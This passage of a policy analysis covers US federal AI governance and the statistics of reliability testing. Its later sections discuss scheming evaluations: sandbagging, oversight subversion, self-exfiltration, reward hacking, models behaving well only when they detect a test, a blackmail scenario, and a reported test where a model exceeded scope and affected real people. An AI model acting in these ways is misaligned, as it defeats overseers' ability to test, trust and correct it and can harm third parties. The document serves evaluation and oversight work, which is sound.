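The Pentagon also has reasons to keep some of its own terms. Probasco points out that the department has authority over both the developers and the users of its systems, so it can require users to understand a system, whereas NIST can only advise. She would therefore keep "responsible" and "traceable". The pending revision also suggests a risk in relying on NIST's definitions, because the Commerce Department could then change what the military requires of its AI by editing them for reasons unrelated to defense.

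The most sensible vocabulary would use NIST's terms for properties that testers everywhere measure in similar ways and a separate term for the ability to stop a system. The 2026 memorandum comes close to this. It follows the standard wording for reliability and robustness and defines controllability separately, but that definition is less explicit about stopping a system than either the Pentagon's principle or MANAGE 2.4.

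### Accepting a risk or meeting a condition

NIST and the Pentagon differ more in how they reason about risk. For NIST, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and an organization can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept it. The Pentagon's principles read more like conditions. They commit the department to being able to disengage its systems, even those that are unlikely to go wrong.

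In addition to weighing, NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing or deploying a system when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. The principles also require some weighing, since they set no minimum level of effectiveness. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance either, so the agency has to decide how much risk to accept.

The two agents that order spare parts for an air base show how a tolerance becomes a threshold. Each places 500 orders a day. Suppose a wrong order costs the base $400 on average and the commander will accept average losses of $2,000 a day. That allows five wrong orders a day, an error rate of 1 percent. The first agent gets one order in 10,000 wrong and passes easily. The second gets 25 wrong every day, so it passes only if the clerk cancels at least 20 of them while they wait in the queue.

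Suppose also that a supplier renumbers its parts about once every five years, which makes every order wrong. The first agent sends out at least 1,000 bad orders during the two days it takes to shut down, at a cost of $400,000. Spread over five years, this is about $220 a day, or $240 with ordinary errors, which is still far below $2,000. The playbook describes a typical risk score as impact multiplied by likelihood, and that score gives the commander no reason to ask for a faster way to stop the agent.

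She might want one anyway, because losing $400,000 at once could use up the year's parts budget. She then needs a second tolerance, for the worst single incident. If she sets it at $50,000, the base can absorb 125 bad orders, which an agent working around the clock places in six hours. Detection and shutdown together can therefore take no more than six hours, a limit the first agent exceeds. The second agent passes if the clerk notices the problem and halts the agent within seven hours, because the queue holds back the most recent hour's orders.

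The calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs. An average cost of $400 might not include the cost of an aircraft that cannot fly because the right part never came. A draft guide that NIST released in October 2026 would help agencies describe technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. Comments on the draft close on December 7 (NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026)).

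The estimate of one renumbering every five years is even less certain, and there may be no basis for estimating how often a new kind of failure will occur. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is high or low. This is a good reason to require that a system can be stopped, because the requirement applies even when the likelihood of failure is unknown. Risk tolerance can then determine how fast the shutdown must be and how often staff should rehearse it. For example, a tool that suggests titles for internal memos still needs an off switch, but staff don't need to practice using it every month.

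### Rules for auditors and civilian agencies

GAO's accountability framework, published in June 2021, is mainly a set of practices and questions for managers and auditors, organized into four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Evidence of reliability falls mostly under performance, while drift falls under monitoring. NIST's *Govern* chapter repeatedly refers readers to GAO's framework for help with documentation. It also suggests that organizations record how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. An auditor can check whether an agency has recorded this limit, but neither GAO nor NIST specifies what it should be.

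OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, has more force. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it in use and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

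The required practices combine the two kinds of reasoning. They are conditions, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive one in writing after finding that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The duty to discontinue a system differs from governability. It applies when an agency has not followed the required practices, even if the system works well, and an agency could meet it by retiring the system in an orderly way. It does not ensure that an operator can halt a misbehaving system at once. The requirements for human oversight and a fail-safe come closer to ensuring this.

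### Directive 505 and the rescinded memorandum

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For the intelligence agencies, the main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, which Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The directive requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to establish a common risk management framework for AI. Each agency must use that framework to identify, assess and manage its AI risks, and must have a process for deciding whether an AI is appropriate for a given use.

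The directive gives agencies considerable discretion over reliability. They must test their AI for unexpected changes in performance, continuously or as often as they judge necessary. They can also waive minimum practices, as long as they report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days. An agency that expects a change to its AI to seriously disrupt another agency's work must normally give at least 30 days' notice. Other provisions, on model registries and audits, cover agencies' records.

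The directive's provisions on human control mostly address what people do with a system's output. Intelligence staff must be able to review, challenge and "reject or replace" AI-derived recommendations. Chief AI officers oversee each system until it is retired, and agencies need processes for responding to unexpected outputs. An analyst who can reject a bad summary has some control over its effects, but may be unable to stop the tool from producing another for a colleague.

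Under the directive, the risk framework must "at a minimum" incorporate the use restrictions and minimum practices from President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its companion AI framework, both from October 2024. This is the risk framework's weak point, because President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

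The rescission leaves the status of Directive 505 unclear. "Associated guidance" almost certainly includes the companion framework, and could conceivably include the directive, which states that it advances the old memorandum's goals. But the directive also rests on the National Security Act and other authorities that the president left in place, so the better reading is that it survived. It is less clear whether its minimum practices did. One could argue that they lapsed with their source, or that the intelligence community had made them its own rules, which remain in force until the Director of National Intelligence changes them. The second view has the practical advantage of keeping minimum practices in place while agencies wait for new ones.

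The new White House memorandum replaces the old one mostly with instructions to write further policy. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for national security systems, until September 3, 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day, so part of the replacement may never be public. After that guidance comes out, agencies must update their own policies and review them every year. An official who still relies on Directive 505 should therefore check whether the new policy has superseded the directive's minimum practices.

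The policy has to match civilian AI governance rules such as M-25-21 only "to the extent appropriate", so OMB and the Committee could leave out practices such as the duty to discontinue a noncompliant use. The president was stricter about cybersecurity. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), he set cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed the civilian ones. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticizes the memorandum for giving agencies little detail on how to keep their use of AI consistent with constitutional rights.

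Defense and intelligence officials also had until October 3 to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and submit it for White House review. Despite its broad title, the strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems by setting baseline security practices. A summary tool could keep its data secret, resist tampering and stay online, and still present unconfirmed reports as facts. Unless the strategy goes beyond its stated purpose, minimum practices for reliability and controllability will have to come from the OMB and Committee policy or from the agencies.

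## Measuring reliability within a defined use

Once an agency has decided how many errors it can accept, it has to run trials to find out whether a machine learning model stays below that number. Testers write down the use, define a failure, sample realistic inputs, run the system on them repeatedly and grade the output. They then estimate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be and compare that figure with a threshold the agency set beforehand. The arithmetic is easy, but a careless choice at any earlier step can make the result meaningless.

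### From a defined use to graded results

The intelligence agency might define the use of its summary tool as trained analysts summarizing typed or scanned English reports of 2 to 40 pages, from three named offices, in at most 300 words. This definition is specific enough for two people to agree that a 60-page report or a handwritten note falls outside it. The definition should also specify the model version, the standing instruction and the software that fetches the reports, because a test result applies only to that combination.

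Some failures matter more than others. A summary that turns an unconfirmed missile test into a confirmed one could mislead a policymaker, while one that runs to 310 words is a nuisance. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models object that standard accuracy scores count all failures equally. The agency can avoid this by setting a maximum failure rate for each level of severity, for example 0.1 percent for summaries that change a report's meaning, 1 percent for those that omit a main finding and 5 percent for those that break formatting rules. At 200 summaries a day, the 0.1 percent limit still allows one misleading summary every five days on average.

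The agency should choose the thresholds before anyone sees results. Otherwise, after four failures in 300 summaries, it may be tempted to set the acceptable failure rate at 1.5 percent so that the model passes, or to reclassify one of the failures as a matter of taste.

The best source of test inputs is usually the agency's own recent reports, drawn at random so that unusual ones appear about as often as they do in daily work. A developer may have trained its model on public test questions, deliberately or not. NIST launched a program in 2026 that tests models on data they have not encountered, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Classified reports offer the same protection as long as the vendor never gets them. Even a perfect sample helps only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in service, and a model that recognizes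 tests might not.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same report can yield a good summary in one run and a bad one in the next. Testers therefore run each input several times with the settings analysts will use. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times.

Someone then has to grade the output, and people are worse at this than most test plans assume. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from education. In British clinical examinations, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In computing courses, 28 graders who shared a rubric showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they graded the same work twice.

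AI graders are cheaper and often more consistent than human graders, but consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. A grader that overlooks a missing caveat one week will probably overlook it the next. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent graded the same 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, and no exam crossed a grade boundary. However, the agent's two sets of marks agreed more closely with each other than with the human grader's.

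Testers can check a grader, human or AI, by planting known errors in some summaries, counting how many it catches, and correcting for the misses. If a grader catches 80 percent of real failures, testers need 373 clean trials to support a claim that would take 299 with a perfect grader. Someone else needs to review the failures a grader reports, since a grader that wrongly rejects 1 percent of good summaries would record about three failures in 300 trials of a perfect tool.

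### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want that probability to be so low that a clean run would be surprising unless the true failure rate were below p. For a confidence level C, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

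With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A test plan can also allow a failure, but it then requires more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
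| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Running n trials without a failure puts an upper bound of roughly 3/n on the failure rate, so lowering the threshold tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. Showing 99.999 percent success ("five nines") would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and few agencies could pay analysts to grade that many summaries.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, a run of 299 clean trials would happen at most one time in twenty. Commanders will tend to hear this as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent, which is a slightly different claim. To make that claim, a tester needs a starting assumption about how likely different rates are. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, recommend this Bayesian approach for reporting a model's probability of success.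 A tester who starts by treating every rate as equally likely needs 298 clean trials instead of 299.

A clean-run test, which allows no failures, often rejects good systems. A tool that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the 1 percent threshold, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tool that fails 0.1 percent of the time still fails the test about one time in four. If the plan allows one failure in 473 trials, the second tool passes 92 percent of the time. The extra trials mostly protect the vendor, but they also make the agency less likely to reject a tool it wants.

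Retesting makes a tool more likely to pass by chance. A tool with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test. If the vendor can try ten times on fresh samples and report the best result, that chance rises to 40 percent. A test report should therefore count every attempt, including any abandoned after an early failure.

When failures do occur, the threshold applies to the upper bound, not the observed rate. Two failures in 1,000 trials give an observed rate of 0.2 percent but an upper bound of about 0.63 percent. The tool therefore meets a 1 percent threshold but has not yet been shown to meet a 0.5 percent threshold.

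A model can also meet the overall bound while failing more often on one type of report. If a tenth of the reports are scans, a random sample of 299 will contain about 30 of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for scans is 9.5 percent. An agency that needs the same bound for scans as for reports overall has to test about 299 scans or remove them from the approved use.

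### Consistency and robustness

Accuracy is the share of trials on which a system is right. Two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If a tool succeeds on 97 percent of tries and its failures are independent, it succeeds ten times in a row only about 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). This matters for an AI agent whose task has ten steps that must all go right. Another tool with 97 percent accuracy could always handle 97 reports in 100 and always fail on the other three. It would succeed ten times in a row on 97 percent of the reports.

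Researchers at Princeton University prefer failures that recur on the same cases, because engineers can find those cases and work around them. This is right if the cases are recognizable, as with scans. Otherwise, consistent failures may be worse, since running the tool again and comparing the two summaries will never reveal them.

Many published scores don't measure consistency. Developers often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time on every task scores 94 percent on pass@4, but would succeed on all four tries only 6 percent of the time. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that even success on a single try measures capability rather than reliability, and find that the two diverge on long agent tasks.

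The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers scored 18 models on a single try and on whether they were right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

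Most of that drop is expected, because four independent attempts that each succeed 96 to 98 percent of the time would all succeed only 85 to 92 percent of the time. Small, scattered lapses can therefore explain the lower scores without any special weakness in the models. All five models got every family right at least once in four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Among weaker models, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right consistently reached 80 points.

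Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong in four tries, which makes the set harder for models than everyday work of the same kind. The figures therefore don't measure how often a federal system would fail. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a tool that summarizes typed text may do better than the averages suggest, while the results are more concerning for one that reads charts and scanned pages.

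Robustness concerns changes in the input, and there is evidence that small changes can matter even when the meaning stays the same. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on "cousin prompts", which express similar requests with slight differences, and found that near-perfect scores on a standard instruction-following test did not necessarily carry over. Princeton University's team found that agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but had trouble with reworded requests.

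How much sensitivity to wording matters depends on who writes the instruction. The summary tool sends the model the same hidden instruction every time, so its testers can focus on varying the reports. On a general chat platform, thousands of users phrase the same request differently, so a score from a single phrasing is weak evidence. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how many rewordings a test needs before its average stabilizes.

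Testers should keep inputs outside the defined use in a separate set with its own criterion, such as whether the tool gives a warning. Mixing them into the main sample would make both results harder to interpret.

### Knowing when it does not know

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. Its confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property statisticians call discrimination. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and attaches "80 percent sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help an analyst decide which answers to check. Princeton University researchers found that most of the agents they tested could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

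A simpler test is whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Intelligence Benchmarking*) includes such a test, AA-Omniscience, in its index of model performance. The firm reports how often a model guessed instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

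These differences are large for models that buyers might consider interchangeable, but they are easy to misread because the rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and 59 percent of the rest incorrectly is wrong on 5.9 percent of all questions, while one that answers 40 percent correctly and 11 percent of the rest incorrectly is wrong on 6.6 percent.

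A model can also do well on one property and badly on another. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on the Google test but also guessed most often of these four. An agency therefore has to test for the behavior it needs. For the summary tool, testers could remove a page from some reports and check whether the summary mentions the gap or fills it with something plausible.

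### Trials that fail together

The formula for clean trials assumes that each trial is independent of the others. Test sets often break this assumption, because filling in 30 templates with ten sets of names and dates is quicker than writing 300 separate prompts. If the model can handle a template, it will probably handle all ten versions.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)r for m prompts per template and a correlation r between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. Zero failures then put an upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate, compared with 1 percent if the prompts were treated as independent.

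More versions of the same templates barely help. Even with thousands of versions per template, the 30 templates could never provide more information than 60 independent trials at that correlation. New templates add much more than new names. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs, since five runs on each of 60 reports produce 300 trials but cover only 60 different reports. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

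In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave models grade-school math problems in which a program varied the numbers. They found that failures were concentrated on certain versions of a problem. By sampling heavily where failures were likely, they cut the number of runs needed for a precise estimate of reliability by a factor of up to 156. An agency could likewise test more heavily on scans or reports full of tables, as long as it then weights the results to match the mix in daily use. The method depends on knowing roughly where the failures are, which testers know less well for free-form summaries than for arithmetic with a few adjustable numbers.

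Failures can also coincide after deployment, because many offices may run copies of one model that share the same blind spots. Suppose a hundred offices each get a daily report wrong 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, about one office is wrong on a typical day. If they are completely shared, all hundred offices make the same mistake about one day in a hundred and none on the other days. The average error rate is the same, but the second pattern could exceed any limit the agency has set for a single incident.

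Shared failures also weaken the common practice of having one copy of a model check another's work. If each copy misses 5 percent of errors independently, both miss 0.25 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both miss 2.6 percent, about ten times as many. A different model or a person may add more protection as the checker, even if less accurate alone.

Wrong answer keys can distort any of these measurements. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, an earlier version of *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), reports that pervasive labeling errors in popular tests hid real model failures. If 3 percent of the keys are wrong, nobody can tell a model that fails 1 percent of the time from one that never fails. The researchers built cleaned "platinum" versions of the tests, and the 2025 paper treats only a score of 100 percent as a pass.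 This standard can identify the hardest level of task at which a model is still dependable. Wrong keys distort calibration even more, as Princeton University's team found on a test of customer service agents. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

### What NIST asks evaluators to report

The 2025 AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, recommended that NIST publish guidelines to help federal agencies run evaluations for their own missions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the most relevant general guidance, a draft called AI 800-2 that CAISI released on January 30, 2026. The draft covers automated tests of language models and agents. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

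CAISI asks evaluators to qualify their claims and report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, according to the trade site Executive Gov. Under the draft, according to Princeton University's comment, evaluators should also document the settings they used, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and check the test itself for bugs. The draft also treats releasing full transcripts and measuring worst-case behavior as emerging practices. Random variation has two sources, according to the draft, which are the model's varying answers to the same question and the choice of questions.

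Most of this would work well for a reliability claim, but the draft focuses on what models can do and treats the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Their argument is the better one for federal buyers, who cannot tell from a standard error around an average whether the failures were harmless or fell on the same few reports.

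The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and in December the center's list of updates on NIST's website showed no final version. The center, now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs its national security evaluations toward demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much AI improves what people can do. An agency that wants guidance on reliability in its own use may get more from NIST's August draft on designing evaluations, which ANSI describes as a four-stage method.

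NIST AI 800-3, a report published in February 2026, covers the statistics more fully. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider range of questions the test represents. An agency almost always wants to know generalized accuracy. Suppose testers run the summary tool 50 times on each of 100 reports, and it always succeeds on 90 of them and always fails on the other ten. Its benchmark accuracy is 90 percent, with almost no uncertainty. Its accuracy on future reports could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent, because the evidence comes from only 100 reports.

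For such estimates, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that allows for questions of differing difficulty. In a demonstration on 22 language models and three public tests, NIST found that the method could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and quantify uncertainty more efficiently than common alternatives. It can also show how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from the model's changing answers. But the method depends on its assumptions being right, and the data give a regression little information when nearly every answer is correct. For a threshold of 0.1 percent, the count of clean, independent trials is still easier to defend as evidence.

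### Drift and new model versions

Each of these bounds applies to one version of a system and one mix of inputs, so 299 failure-free trials of an old version establish no bound for a new one. A better reputation is no substitute for new trials. Princeton University researchers compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly. Current models are newer than those, but the finding is reason enough not to assume that an upgrade is better in every respect.

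After a model is updated, testers have to repeat a test of the original size to restore the original claim about its failure rate. A spot check of 60 trials with no failures bounds the new version's failure rate at 4.9 percent, so it cannot support a claim of 1 percent.

They should also run the old and new versions on the same reports and compare the results. If the old version fails on three reports out of 600 and the new version fails on three completely different ones, the failure rate is the same, but the analysts' knowledge of where the tool goes wrong is out of date. This comparison can reuse the old test set, but the new bound needs fresh reports, because engineers who have spent months fixing failures on the old set may have tuned the tool to it.

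Performance can also change without any update, as when an office starts sending scans from its archive. If the tool fails on 0.5 percent of typed reports and 4 percent of scans, its overall failure rate rises from 0.85 to 1.9 percent when the share of scans grows from 10 to 40 percent. Logging the length, format and source of incoming reports would reveal this shift before anyone graded a summary.

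Other changes show up only in the output, so someone has to keep grading a sample. CAISI's report on monitoring after deployment, AI 800-4, gathers current practices and challenges from workshops and published research, according to NIST. The agency still has to choose the sample size and the number of failures that triggers a review. Suppose the tool normally fails 0.5 percent of the time, analysts grade 50 random summaries a week, and two failures in a week trigger a review. False alarms would then occur about once every nine months. If the failure rate jumped to 3 percent, a review would be triggered in a little over two weeks on average. If it rose to 1.5 percent, which also exceeds a 1 percent threshold, that would take nearly six weeks on average. An agency that cannot tolerate that delay has to grade more summaries.

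## Testing whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend

A model could pass random trials by behaving well only when it is observed, as a restaurant can pass repeated announced inspections by cleaning its kitchen before each one. Nobody has to program this, because developers reward the behavior they can see, and a model may learn to do what earns a reward under observation instead of what they intended. An "aim" here is a result that the model's actions tend to bring about, whether or not the model wants anything.

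Random sampling can miss a model that pursues unintended aims because the model rarely has occasion to misbehave. Suppose a summary tool distorts only reports about replacing the model it runs on, and one report in 5,000 is about that. A random sample of 299 reports will contain no such reports 94 percent of the time. Testers can solve this by writing such reports themselves.

A model that recognizes tests is harder to deal with. Suppose the model distorts 5 percent of these reports when it takes them for real work, but none when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it will distort only about 0.5 percent of the testers' reports, and it has an 8 percent chance of distorting none of 500. The testers would then report an upper bound of 0.6 percent for a model whose rate in real work is 5 percent. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would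 only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 percent rate.

### From reliability to scheming

In its October 2025 memorandum, Apollo Research argued that federal reliability tests should check for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues unintended goals. Under the memorandum's definition, a reliable model does its assigned work and also avoids doing undesirable things, so a scheming model is unreliable however well it does that work. In test settings, models have already underperformed on purpose and sabotaged evaluations.

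The argument also depends on the premise that a model's behavior in a staged scenario helps predict its behavior at work, and most of the disagreement about these tests concerns that premise. Apollo Research also calls scheming capabilities a red flag, but under its definition of reliability, having them makes a model less reliable only if the model acts on them. For example, a model that can lie convincingly when an instructor asks it to play a spy in a training exercise may still be reliable.

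Apollo Research wants the tests to cover at least eight behaviors.

| Behavior | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Tries to disable the means by which people oversee it |
| Self-exfiltration | Tries to copy what it takes to be its own parameters to another place |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately performs below its ability |
| Sabotage | Actively undermines a task or a system |
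| Covert whistleblowing | Secretly reports information without telling the user |
| Reward hacking | Raises its score without doing the work the score stands for |
| Covert privilege escalation | Secretly gains access to a restricted tool |
| Intentional lying | Deliberately misstates facts, including facts about its own actions and abilities |

Some unintended behaviors don't require a hidden goal. A coding model might change a test so that its faulty code passes, then disclose the change in its report. This is reward hacking, and it is a reliability failure even when disclosed. Sandbagging, in which a model hides a skill during testing, deserves special attention because it undermines other tests. An agency may then approve the model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

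The relevant behaviors also depend on what the system can do. A summarizer that can only return text to an analyst has no restricted tools to access, though it can still underperform or misstate facts. An agent that orders spare parts and exchanges messages with suppliers has many more ways to misbehave.

### How a behavioral test works

Testers give the model a staged job. For the ordering agent, this might be keeping an air base supplied with parts. The testers then add a conflict of goals. The agent's instructions might stress full shelves, while a message in its files shows that the base's managers want to cut spending. Software records the agent's orders, messages and any written reasoning the testers can see. Graders then count the runs in which the agent did something on the list, such as telling the managers that it had cut spending when it had not. The testers also run the job without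 the conflict to measure how often the agent makes the same false report by mistake.

In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about Apollo Research's tests, the speaker explains that a model's goal may come from its instructions, the surrounding context or the model itself. A covert act is the clearest sign of a propensity to scheme when the testers supplied no goal. If they supplied one, the model may just be following it too zealously.

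The rate of false reports in a test scenario describes only runs of that scenario. If an agent makes false reports in 10 percent of the runs, and a conflict like the one tested arises in one of every 1,000 real uses, an agency could expect about one false report in 10,000 uses. But agencies rarely know how often such conflicts arise, so the 10 percent figure is more useful for comparing models than for predicting incidents.

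A measured rate of zero is also hard to interpret. By the formula used for other trials with no failures, zero incidents in 500 runs are still consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 percent per run. If daily use resembled the test, that could mean about 60 incidents a day in 10,000 uses.

### Training a model not to act covertly

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training could reduce this kind of behavior. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found problematic behavior in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

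The researchers then trained o3 and o4-mini, which had already gone through OpenAI's usual alignment training, to read a set of general principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. The rate of covert actions fell from about 13 percent, which was o3's rate before the additional training, to 0.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

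The models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. To find out whether this affected o3's behavior, the researchers edited its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed such statements, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted them. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

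Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If removing it raised the trained model's rate by the same proportion, that rate would go from 0.4 to about 0.7 percent, still far below 13 percent. Awareness could explain the whole drop only if it affected the trained model much more strongly, which is possible because training a model to spot opportunities to scheme might also make it better at spotting tests. The study gives good reason to think the training helped, but 0.4 percent is not a safe estimate of how often the trained model would act covertly once deployed.

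### Results on newer models

Apollo Research has since tested newer models for several developers and summarizes the results in *Scheming research*. In March 2026, it reported low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, comparable to those of two earlier models. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5, released in April, or GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. As of May, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had observed. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All of these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

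Comparisons with recent models can hide a gradual decline. If each of five releases were 20 percent worse than the one before, testers might not call any of them substantially worse, yet the fifth would be about two and a half times as bad as the starting point. Agencies should set an absolute limit, or at least compare every candidate with the same older model.

Lower rates of visible misbehavior can also be misleading. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning used to train production models makes them more reward-seeking, or more inclined to do whatever their grader appears to reward. A strongly reward-seeking model would do well on a test whose grader penalizes scheming, but that result would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading it.

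The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. Some of the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

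The observed rate is 21 percent, but with only 43 runs, the true rate for that setup could plausibly be from 10 to 36 percent. The rate doesn't apply to a document tool without internet access. The incident is still important because nobody designed the test to tempt the model into misbehaving. But it is better evidence of unreliability than of scheming, since a model can exceed its instructions while pursuing the goal its testers gave it.

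XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in testing, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they recognized the tests, a federal buyer may not see the improvement in actual use.

### Objections to the tests

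A year earlier, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI had criticized the field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared scheming research to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers saw sentences in what may have been nearly random signing. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, and found that trainers were unconsciously prompting it. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

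Summerfield and colleagues object that many test scenarios are contrived. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after learning of his affair from an email. The scenario's designers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that such results reveal little about how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also suggest that tests giving a model conflicting instructions about shutting down include a control with the same conflict over something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much about dessert, its wavering about shutdown is weak evidence that it resists being turned off.

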